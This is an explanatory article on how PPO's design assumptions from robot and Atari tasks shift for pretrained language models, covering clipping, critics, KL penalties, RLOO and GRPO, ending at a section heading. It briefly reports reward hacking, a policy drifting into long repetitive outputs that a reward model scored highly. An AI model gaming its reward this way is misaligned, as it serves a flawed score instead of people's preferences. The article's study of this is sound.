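# How pretrained language policies change the assumptions behind PPO

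## What PPO was designed for

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. AI developers later applied it to large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls PPO the dominant algorithm for reinforcement learning on these models, but it counts any method that keeps PPO's central rule, and many of those methods have dropped other parts.

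The simulated robots used to test PPO in 2017 began with random movements. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large body of text, and usually after further training on example answers, so it can already do much of what earns reward. Each part of PPO addresses a difficulty of learning from scratch in a simulator. A pretrained model may not have all of those difficulties, or may have them in a different form.

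### One example: balancing a pole

A classic control exercise has a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. At every timestep the program pushes the cart left or right, and the episode ends when the pole falls. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The *action* is the push. A *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each action in a state. In PPO the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, written θ. Suppose the reward is 1 for every timestep the pole stays up. The *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, is then the number of timesteps left before the pole falls.

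Suppose the pole leans right, and pushing right leads to 46 more steps on average while pushing left leads to 34. These averages are the action values. The *value* of the state is the average of the action values under the policy, which is 40 if the policy pushes each way half the time. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, so it is +6 for right and −6 for left. The advantage depends on the policy because it compares an action with what the policy does on average. If the policy pushed right 90 percent of the time and the action values stayed the same, the value of the state would be 44.8 and the advantage of pushing right would shrink to 1.2.

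The program has to estimate the numbers 46, 34 and 40 from episodes. To help, PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the expected return from the state alone.

### The policy gradient

Write J(θ) for the expected return of the policy with weights θ. Every possible episode τ has a probability P(τ) under that policy and a return R(τ), so

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ), summed over all episodes τ.

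Only P depends on the weights. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, and therefore

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ].

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, which a program can estimate by running the policy and recording what happens. Now P(τ) is a long product: the probability of the starting state, then for each step the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient removes every term in which θ does not appear. All the physics of the cart drops out. What remains, with π(a | s) for the policy's probability of action a in state s, is

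∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a | s) R(τ) ], summed over the steps of the episode.

The program can improve the policy without a model of how the cart moves by raising the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method.

Two changes make the estimate less noisy and leave its average alone. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return from that step onward can stand in for R(τ). And the program may subtract from the return any number b(s) that depends only on the state, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

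Subtracting a baseline b(s) that depends only on the state doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because the baseline term is zero when summed over the actions a:

Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

When the baseline b(s) is the value of the state, each action's weight is its advantage. In the example, both pushes have positive returns, so plain REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever one it samples. With the baseline, the probability of pushing right goes up and that of pushing left goes down. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible, though the advantage must itself be estimated.

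### Why old data needs a probability ratio

The policy gradient is an average over what the *current* policy does. After a single update the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and strictly speaking the program should throw the batch away and collect a new one. That is wasteful, and the remedy is to reweight. For any state, with π_old for the policy that collected the data and π_new for the updated one,

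Σ π_new(a | s) A(a) = Σ π_old(a | s) × [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ] × A(a), summed over the actions a.

The fraction in the middle is the *probability ratio*. Suppose an update raises the probability of pushing right from 0.5 to 0.75. Each recorded push to the right now counts 1.5 times, and each push to the left counts 0.5 times. The expected advantage calculated from the old data is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−6) = 3. This equals the expected advantage under the new policy, 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−6) = 3.

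Reweighting corrects only for the change in action probabilities. A policy that pushes right more often will also steer the cart into states that the old batch hardly contains, and the advantages in that batch were estimated for the old policy. Theorists have bounded the resulting error by a quantity that grows with the distance between the two policies. The reweighted estimate is good near the old policy but can be badly wrong far from it. A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to be reliable. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated optimization on one batch without such a limit often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

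### The clipped objective

An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), enforced the limit directly. It maximized the reweighted advantage under a hard cap on the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This worked, but it required a quadratic approximation of the constraint, and it did not combine with networks that share weights between policy and critic. PPO aims for the same reliability with ordinary gradient steps. Its objective for one recorded action with estimated advantage A is

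min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

and the program maximizes the average over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε by 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2 the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Take the push to the right, with advantage +6, after an update has raised its ratio to 1.5. The unclipped term is 9 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 6 = 7.2, so the objective is 7.2. It would also be 7.2 at a ratio of 1.3 or 2. The curve is flat there, the gradient is zero, and this sample no longer pushes the probability up. The minimum matters in the opposite case, where an action with a negative advantage has become *more* likely:

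| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of this sample on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +6 | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 | none |
| 1.5 | −6 | −9 | −7.2 | −9 | lowers it |
| 0.5 | +6 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 | raises it |
| 0.5 | −6 | −3 | −4.8 | −4.8 | none |

The objective ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the score. A change that lowers the score still counts in full, so the gradient can undo it.

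At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect until the program takes further steps on the same data. Clipping also removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the clipping range, but doesn't keep it within that range. All actions share the same network weights, so steps taken for other samples can push a ratio well past 1.2. Each ratio also concerns only one sampled action, so Qi and colleagues describe it as a noisy single-sample estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved.

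"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, with one million timesteps and three random seeds per task. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. A penalty on KL divergence scored between 0.62 and 0.74 across seven settings. Having some limit therefore raised the average by about one point, and clipping at 0.2 beat the best KL penalty by about 0.08. Seven small tasks and three seeds are weak evidence for the second difference.

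Better support for the first came later, in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), which trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying over 50 design choices. ("On-policy" methods learn from data generated by the current policy or a very recent version of it.) PPO's objective performed best on four of the robots and near the top on the fifth. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, a variant that reweights old data without limiting how far the policy moves, did worse on all five. The researchers attribute this to data going stale within an iteration, and call trust-region optimization crucial for learning from few samples.

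### Advantage estimates and the critic

The objective needs an advantage for every recorded action. The obvious estimate, the return minus the critic's prediction, is noisy because the return also depends on what happens after the action. Suppose the program pushes right, which is the good move, but then makes several clumsy pushes, and the pole falls after 28 steps. If the critic predicted 40, the estimate is 28 − 40 = −12, so the good push gets a negative advantage because of later mistakes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a study of PPO for training language models on human preferences, names two sources of this variance: random events in the environment and the policy's own random choices. The variance grows with episode length because more of each return is unrelated to the action being judged.

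The alternative is to look one step ahead and let the critic V fill in the rest:

δ = reward + γ V(next state) − V(state).

Here γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the critic puts the next state at 44, then with γ = 1 the estimate is 1 + 44 − 40 = 5. That is close to the true 6, and the later clumsiness doesn't affect it. But an inaccurate critic biases the estimate. In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than variance, because more samples average out variance, while training on a biased estimate can settle on a poor policy however much data it uses.

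Their compromise, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the one-step estimates δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on from the present step onward, with shrinking weights:

A = δ₀ + (γλ) δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the one-step estimate remains, which has low variance but is biased by any errors in the critic. At 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full discounted return minus V(state). Using the critic as a baseline adds no bias even when its predictions are bad, by the argument about b(s) above. When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions also replace rewards not yet counted, and errors in those predictions do bias the estimate. In PPO's robot experiments, γ was 0.99 and λ was 0.95, so the weights fade over roughly 17 steps.

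Schulman and colleagues tried the range of λ values on the cart-pole task and on simulated walking robots. They found that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best and that λ = 0 was too biased to be useful. For a two-legged robot learning to stand up, using a critic always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the gain on that task came from using the critic as a baseline.

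The critic learns by regression. After each batch, the program adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. The 2015 paper points out that the order of updates matters, because if the critic fitted the newest batch perfectly before the policy update, every δ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. In control tasks this second network needs little computation. For the walking robots it took about 30 numbers as input and had three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. It could also learn quickly, because every timestep of an episode supplied a reward.

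### The entropy bonus and repeated passes

A policy learns only about actions that it samples. If early luck drives the probability of pushing right to 0.99, the program will rarely find out that a push to the left was the better choice in some states. Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For two actions it is 0.69 at fifty-fifty and 0.06 at 99 to 1. PPO's full objective allows for a bonus proportional to entropy, which gives the policy a reason to keep its options open:

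clipped objective − c₁ × (critic's squared error) + c₂ × (entropy).

The entropy bonus was a minor part of PPO even in the original paper. Schulman and colleagues set its coefficient, c₂, to 0.01 on the Atari games and left the bonus out of the comparison on the seven robot tasks. In a later large study, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that entropy terms clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, where the gain hardly depended on how much entropy they required. They conjecture that a well-chosen initial policy already explores enough.

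Most of the machinery above exists because PPO makes repeated passes over each batch. On the robot tasks, it collected 2,048 timesteps, split them into minibatches of 64 and went through the whole batch 10 times, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch with a single simulated robot. On Atari it made 3 passes. Andrychowicz and colleagues confirm that going over the experience several times is crucial for learning from limited data, and that it often takes little compute because the networks are so small. They also found that advantages computed once at the start become outdated during later passes, and that recomputing them before each pass fixed at least part of the problem.

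### The conditions in which PPO was built and tested

In the standard experiments, the policy starts from random weights, with no information about the task. For robots, it starts with a somewhat narrower spread of actions than the maximum that people often describe. The five robots in the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues accept actions between −1 and 1, and on all but one, the best initial policy centred its actions on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. It also gave nearly the same distribution whatever the robot observed. To get such a policy, the study recommends making the initial weights of the last layer 100 times smaller. Shrinking these weights alone improved the simulated humanoid's score by 66 percent, so the starting policy had a large influence on learning even in control.

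PPO was designed for tasks with small action spaces. The Atari console allows 18 actions, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses all 18 for every game. A robot's action is a short list of continuous numbers, 8 for the four-legged model and 10 for the two-legged model in the 2015 experiments. The policy outputs a normal distribution over each number.

The tasks usually gave rewards throughout an episode. The walking robots received one every hundredth of a second, mostly for forward speed, with a small constant for staying up. PPO had little to learn from in games where points are rare. After 40 million frames, it averaged 42 points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its sparse rewards, and none on Venture.

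Accounts of the environments PPO was designed for most often overstate their randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the main Atari research platform as "fully deterministic": each game starts in the same state, and state and action together determine the outcome. Textbook accounts, and much of the case for variance reduction, instead assume that the same action in the same state can have different results. The original console had no source of randomness, so an agent could score well by memorizing one good sequence of moves. To prevent this, the paper proposes "sticky actions", in which the platform sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one.

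Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) point out in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the PPO paper's seven robot tasks, is also deterministic once the initial state is set. Variance reduction was still useful on those tasks, but apart from differences in the initial state, the variance came from the policy's own sampling.

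Laidlaw and colleagues also offer an explanation of why starting from random behavior worked. In the worst case it should not, because if only one sequence of moves earns a reward, a learner may have to try nearly all of them, and with two actions and 200 steps there are about 10^60. The researchers took 155 deterministic game environments, with 3 to 18 actions each, and enumerated every state so that they could compute exact action values. They then computed how good each action would be if every later move were random. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action that scored best on this measure was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million timesteps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

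Random play often gives a usable signal about which actions are good, and PPO tends to succeed where it does. Laidlaw and colleagues cut some games short to keep the enumeration feasible, so the signal may be less useful in full-length games. Determinism does not seem to fully explain the result. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), the same greedy rule approximately solved more than half of the environments with sticky actions added. They also found that their measure of difficulty could predict the effect of starting from a policy pretrained on human data, so a task's difficulty depends partly on the initial policy.

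### The design reasons

Six reasons account for PPO's parts, and each leans on something that was true of control tasks.

1. **Limit how far each update moves the policy.** The recorded states and advantages belong to the old policy and mislead a new one that has moved too far from it.
2. **Measure that movement by the probability ratio of the sampled action.** With 18 actions, or a bell curve over ten numbers, the ratio is a tolerable stand-in for the distance between two whole distributions.
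3. **Reduce the variance of the advantage estimates.** Over hundreds of steps a return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the later ones.
4. **Train a critic to do it.** States are small, rewards come often, and a second network costs almost nothing.
5. **Keep the policy random enough to explore.** A policy that starts out ignorant can find good actions only by trying them.
6. **Pass over each batch several times.** Gradient steps on a small network are cheap next to fresh experience.

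## How a pretrained language model differs from PPO's original starting point

To use PPO on a language model, a developer first has to define the states and actions. In the usual setup, the *token-level decision process*, the state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the state, and the episode ends when the model produces a special end token or hits a length limit. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe this setup in *Back to Basics* for preference fine-tuning, which trains a model toward responses that people prefer.

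With x for the prompt and y for a response of T tokens, the probability of the response is

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The probability of a cart episode depends partly on physics, but a language model computes every factor in the probability of its response. If a model answers a question with three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the response has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

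The same training run can be described with either a single token or a whole response as the action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls its setup "a bandit environment", meaning a problem with one action and one reward per prompt. The model receives a customer's prompt, returns a complete response and gets a score, which ends the episode. However, the penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to each token.

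### A policy that starts out competent

Before reinforcement learning began, the InstructGPT policy had already been pretrained on internet text and fine-tuned with supervised learning on answers written by human labelers. Labelers who compared outputs preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and preferred prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3. PPO then improved further on the supervised model.

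The starting policy can also contain information about the reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) reports that, before any reinforcement learning, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probability per token to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones.

The strength of this head start depends on the model and the task. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics problems with a *verifiable reward*, which was 1 for an answer that matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models learned from this reward directly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got only about 1 percent of the training problems right and often got stuck repeating words, so the team fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model before training it with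 the reward. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar failure in preference fine-tuning when they ran PPO on a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. The model lost much of its ability to produce language.

### Tens of thousands of actions

The Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues measured has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, while the Atari console has 18 actions. With that vocabulary, there are more than 10^60 possible sequences of 14 tokens. A game with two actions needs 200 steps to reach 10^60 possible sequences.

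A robot's push can take any value in a range, so it has more possible values than a vocabulary has tokens. But neighboring values do nearly the same thing, and a normal distribution that shifts toward one push also shifts toward similar pushes. Tokens have no such ordering, so training on one token affects the probabilities of other tokens only through shared weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

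### Transitions without chance

Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so Ahmadian and colleagues describe the dynamics as fully deterministic. The Atari platform and the MuJoCo simulator were also deterministic, but with text the program can compute the next state without running a simulator. It can also return to any earlier state in a response by copying the text up to that point.

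State transitions are deterministic within a single response. Zheng and colleagues treat the human user as the environment and the whole dialogue between user and model as the state. Under that description, the model's last token does not determine what the user will write next. Similarly, when a model queries a search engine, its last token does not determine the results.

### Most steps have one or two plausible tokens

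A policy that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of ln(32,000), or about 10.4 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty, which is 32,000 in this case.

Ahmadian and colleagues measured how concentrated a real starting policy is, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues. From the second token of a response onward, the model put about 60 percent of its probability on the single most likely token and more than 90 percent on the top 16. Given those shares, its average entropy can be at most about 2.75 nats, which would require an even spread over the 2nd through 16th most likely tokens and another even spread over the remaining 31,984. The true figure is probably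 well below that, because the model is unlikely to spread the leftover probability so evenly.

Entropy drops most right after the first token, then stays low and rises only slightly toward the end of the response. Even so, the *tail tokens*, the many vocabulary entries that each get very little probability, can together hold enough probability to matter. If they hold close to 10 percent, a 100-token response will contain nearly ten of them on average.

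This was one model on one kind of text, and the models that developers now train with verifiable rewards write far longer responses. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show an even stronger concentration. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B work through two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 at about half of them (50.64 percent) and above 0.672 at 20 percent. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same measurement on 45.9 million tokens from three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the top half percent of tokens had entropies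 above about 1.55 in one collection of mathematical reasoning and 1.60 in another.

| Entropy (nats) | Equally likely options | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | half of Qwen3-8B's tokens are below this |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | a fifth of Qwen3-8B's tokens are above this |
| 1.6 | 5.0 | about 0.5 percent of tokens in two reasoning datasets are above this |
| 10.4 | 32,000 | an even spread over Llama's vocabulary |

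Both sets of models are from the Qwen family and most of the material is mathematics, so the exact percentiles may not hold for other models or for creative writing. The concentration itself is unlikely to be peculiar to Qwen, because Llama also shows it on ordinary dialogue.

Entropy stays high at particular tokens. Wang and colleagues find the highest average entropy in words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and in words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". They find the lowest in word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. Guan and colleagues also find that high-entropy tokens are mainly transition words.

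Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forks, meaning places where the reasoning can go in different directions. They tested the idea by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Sharpening the probabilities at high-entropy tokens hurt the model's scores much more than sharpening them at other tokens. Flattening them helped at high-entropy tokens but could produce nonsense elsewhere.

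Other researchers doubt that high-entropy tokens are usually decisions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between "company" and "company's", although little depends on the choice. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens that plan the next stage of a solution and compared them with the 30 percent of tokens highest in entropy. Most planning tokens were in that group, but they made up less than 10 percent of it. The temperature experiment doesn't contradict this, because it changed all the high-entropy tokens at once and would give the same result if only a minority mattered. Entropy seems to be a good way to rule out unimportant tokens, but it does little to identify which of the remaining ones matter.

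Wang and colleagues point out that a standard robot policy draws each action from a normal distribution with a preset width, so its entropy is about the same at every step. By contrast, a language model can go from near-certainty to a choice among five words and back within one sentence, and its average entropy doesn't show this variation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, reports a search agent whose entropy averaged about 0.188 at the start and fell to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Jin and colleagues also find that entropy usually falls further during training with verifiable rewards, which narrows what the model tries.

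### Late rewards and small steps

The walking robots received a reward at every timestep. In preference fine-tuning, as Ahmadian and colleagues describe it, the reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, gives a score only at the end token. Every other token receives at most a small penalty for departing from the starting model. Feedback is even sparser with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and their 32-billion-parameter model, trained in the usual way, averaged 9,644 tokens per response on the 2024 AIME, a length at which a single reward of 0 or 1 has to cover nearly ten thousand actions.

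PPO did badly on Atari games with sparse rewards. A pretrained language model can learn from sparse rewards if its starting policy is competent enough to solve some of its problems, because it then has successes to reinforce. Llama-3.1-8B solved 1 percent of its problems, so it had hardly any.

Training also changes the weights much more slowly. Schulman et al. used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the simulated robots, while Ahmadian et al. and Wang et al. used 10⁻⁶ and Zheng et al. used 5 × 10⁻⁷. The comparison is rough, because tiny changes to several billion weights can still add up to a large change in the output.

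A pretrained policy starts with abilities the reward doesn't measure, which is one reason for caution when training it with PPO. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with PPO, its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced these drops by mixing in further training on ordinary text, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. Zheng and colleagues saw a different kind of damage. The reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 judged the responses no better, and the model settled into long, repetitive patterns that the reward model scored highly.

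### The InstructGPT settings

InstructGPT's developers kept part of the original PPO recipe and changed other parts for their 2022 run. The robot settings come from the 2017 PPO paper.

| | Simulated robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | random weights | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| Clipping interval | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Batch | 2,048 timesteps | 512 responses |
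| Minibatch | 64 timesteps | 64 responses |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 320 | 8 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 1 (no discount) |
| Critic's starting weights | random | copied from the reward model |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | none | coefficient 0.02 |

InstructGPT used the same clipping interval as PPO's original robot experiments. The two runs collected fresh data about the same number of times, since the robots' million timesteps made about 490 batches and InstructGPT's 256,000 responses made 500. But the robot policy took 40 times as many gradient steps on each batch, so clipping had much more policy change to limit.

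The critic also grew. InstructGPT used a critic with 6 billion parameters for every policy size, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion.

### Two kinds of closeness

The last row of the table introduces a limit that the robots never had. Along with the policy in training, the developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for departing from it. Ouyang and colleagues replace the reward r(x, y) by

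r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

with β = 0.02. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference. This *reference penalty* looks much like PPO's machinery, since it also compares the current policy with an earlier one through a ratio of probabilities. But PPO's clip compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, which changes with every batch. The reference stays fixed for the entire run.

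Suppose the model must choose between "Yes" and "No" in some state, the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10, and the reward favors "Yes". Suppose training on each batch multiplies the probability of "Yes" by exactly 1.2, the upper edge of the clipping interval.

| | "Yes" in the reference | "Yes" when the batch was generated | "Yes" after the update | Probability ratio | KL from the reference |
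|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.002 |
| Ninth batch | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| A jump back to the start | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 |

After nine batches, the policy's ratio has stayed within the clipping interval every time, and "Yes" is five times as likely as under the reference. In the last row, a single update returns the policy exactly to the reference. The penalty is now zero, but the ratio is 0.19, far outside the interval, and the advantages in the batch came from a policy that answered "Yes" about half the time.

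Informal accounts sometimes call the reference penalty a trust region, and Zheng and colleagues discuss it together with the probability ratio under the heading "policy constraints". The comparison is partly justified, because at the first batch the reference and the data-generating policy are the same model, so both limits keep the new policy close to that model. A tight enough penalty would also keep successive policies close to each other, since two policies that are each within a *total variation distance* d of the reference can be at most 2d apart. This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

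In practice the penalty is often too weak to have that effect. With β = 0.02, one extra unit of reward offsets the penalty on a log-ratio of 50. On the scale of the InstructGPT reward model, a one-unit advantage means that labelers would prefer the response about 73 percent of the time. Spread evenly over a 100-token response, a log-ratio of 50 makes each token 1.65 times as likely as under the reference. This calculation doesn't depend on how recently the policy generated its data.

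The reference penalty and PPO's clipping also serve different purposes. A developer who collected fresh data after every tiny step would have little use for a trust region, but the reference penalty would still matter. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and Ahmadian and colleagues report that the text loses coherence without it. The penalty changes the objective, making the best policy a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model, while clipping only limits how fast updates approach the best policy.

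Developers do not always use clipping and the reference penalty together. Wang and colleagues used clipping without the penalty, training on rewards from checked answers. Ahmadian and colleagues kept the penalty but did not clip in their experiments with REINFORCE and RLOO, a multi-sample variant that judges each response against others to the same prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also tried putting the reference model in the denominator of PPO's ratio, in place of the policy that generated the data. They expected this to do serious harm, but saw only fluctuations late in training. Also adding the reference penalty made training steadier but the final model worse.

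## The view that pretraining makes most of PPO unnecessary

Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued in 2024 that PPO solves problems that mostly don't arise with pretrained language models. They concluded that in preference fine-tuning, a developer can drop the critic, the clipping and the token-level advantages, go back to REINFORCE, and get a better model with less computation. PPO usually keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. REINFORCE doesn't need the critic.

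### From a strong start to a simple algorithm

Researchers avoided REINFORCE for language because several studies found its gradient estimates too noisy when there are so many possible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that those experiments started from random or weakly trained models. A fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so its responses to a prompt vary much less than the vocabulary would allow. They therefore expect large, noisy updates to be rare.

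The step from concentrated probability to mild gradients can be checked for a single token. A language model gives every vocabulary entry a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities π. When it samples token a, the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the scores is 1 − π(a) for a itself and −π(b) for every other token b. The average squared length of this gradient is

1 − Σ π(b)², summed over the whole vocabulary.

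This quantity is about 0.02 when one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens, and almost 1 for an even spread over 32,000 tokens. Near-certain tokens therefore add very little noise. But their Llama model gave its top token an average probability of 60 percent, which guarantees only that the quantity averages at most 0.64. That limit is above the 0.5 for the cart's even choice between two pushes, so the argument is stronger when pretrained models are compared with the older language experiments than with control tasks. The gradient for a whole response also adds up one such term per token, so noise grows with length.

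Ahmadian and colleagues draw three conclusions from the policy's strong start and the form of the reward. If variance is already low, a λ below 1 does little good and introduces bias from the critic. If updates are small, each new policy stays close to the one that generated the batch, so clipping has almost no effect. And since the reward model scores only finished responses, there is no need to estimate how good partial ones are. They treat the whole response as one action, which relies on the deterministic transitions of text.

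### REINFORCE with a baseline, RLOO and GRPO

Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, with the reference penalty already subtracted. REINFORCE with a baseline follows the gradient

E[ (R(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x) ].

In the simplest version, b is the average of all rewards seen so far in training. This takes almost no computation, but it ignores differences between prompts. If responses to one prompt score around 1 and responses to another score around 6, training with a baseline of 3.5 raises the probability of nearly every response to the second prompt, including the poor ones.

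REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, fixes this by sampling k responses to the same prompt and comparing each with the others:

(1/k) Σᵢ [ R(x, yᵢ) − (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ R(x, yⱼ) ] ∇log π(yᵢ | x), where j runs over every response except i.

Suppose four responses to one prompt get rewards of 1, 3, 4 and 8.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
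|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 | −1.18 |
| B | 3 | 4.33 | −1.33 | −0.39 |
| C | 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 2.67 | +5.33 | +1.57 |

Plain REINFORCE would raise the probability of all four responses, as it did for both pushes of the cart. RLOO raises D, lowers A and B, and leaves C unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that each response's own reward must be left out of its baseline so that the baseline is independent of that response and the gradient estimate is unbiased. With two responses, RLOO raises the better one and lowers the worse one in proportion to the difference in reward.

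Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes the same comparison within a group but computes it differently:

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

In the example, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.55. The mean includes the response's own reward, but this matters little because Rᵢ − mean is always (k−1)/k times the RLOO advantage. With four responses, that factor is 3/4, and changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

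Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference. If the four rewards were 4.0, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.7, a tenth as far apart, the RLOO advantages would shrink to a tenth while the GRPO advantages would stay the same. GRPO therefore gives a prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards as much weight as one with a clear winner. With a verifiable reward and one correct answer in four, GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, neither method learns anything from that prompt.

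ReMax, another method from the same period, compares a sampled response with the response the model produces when it always picks its most likely token. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that ReMax relies on fast simulation, deterministic transitions and a reward for the whole response, which is similar to the reasoning of Ahmadian and colleagues. They mention ReMax as concurrent work and prefer RLOO because it uses every sampled response for training.

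### The experiments in *Back to Basics*

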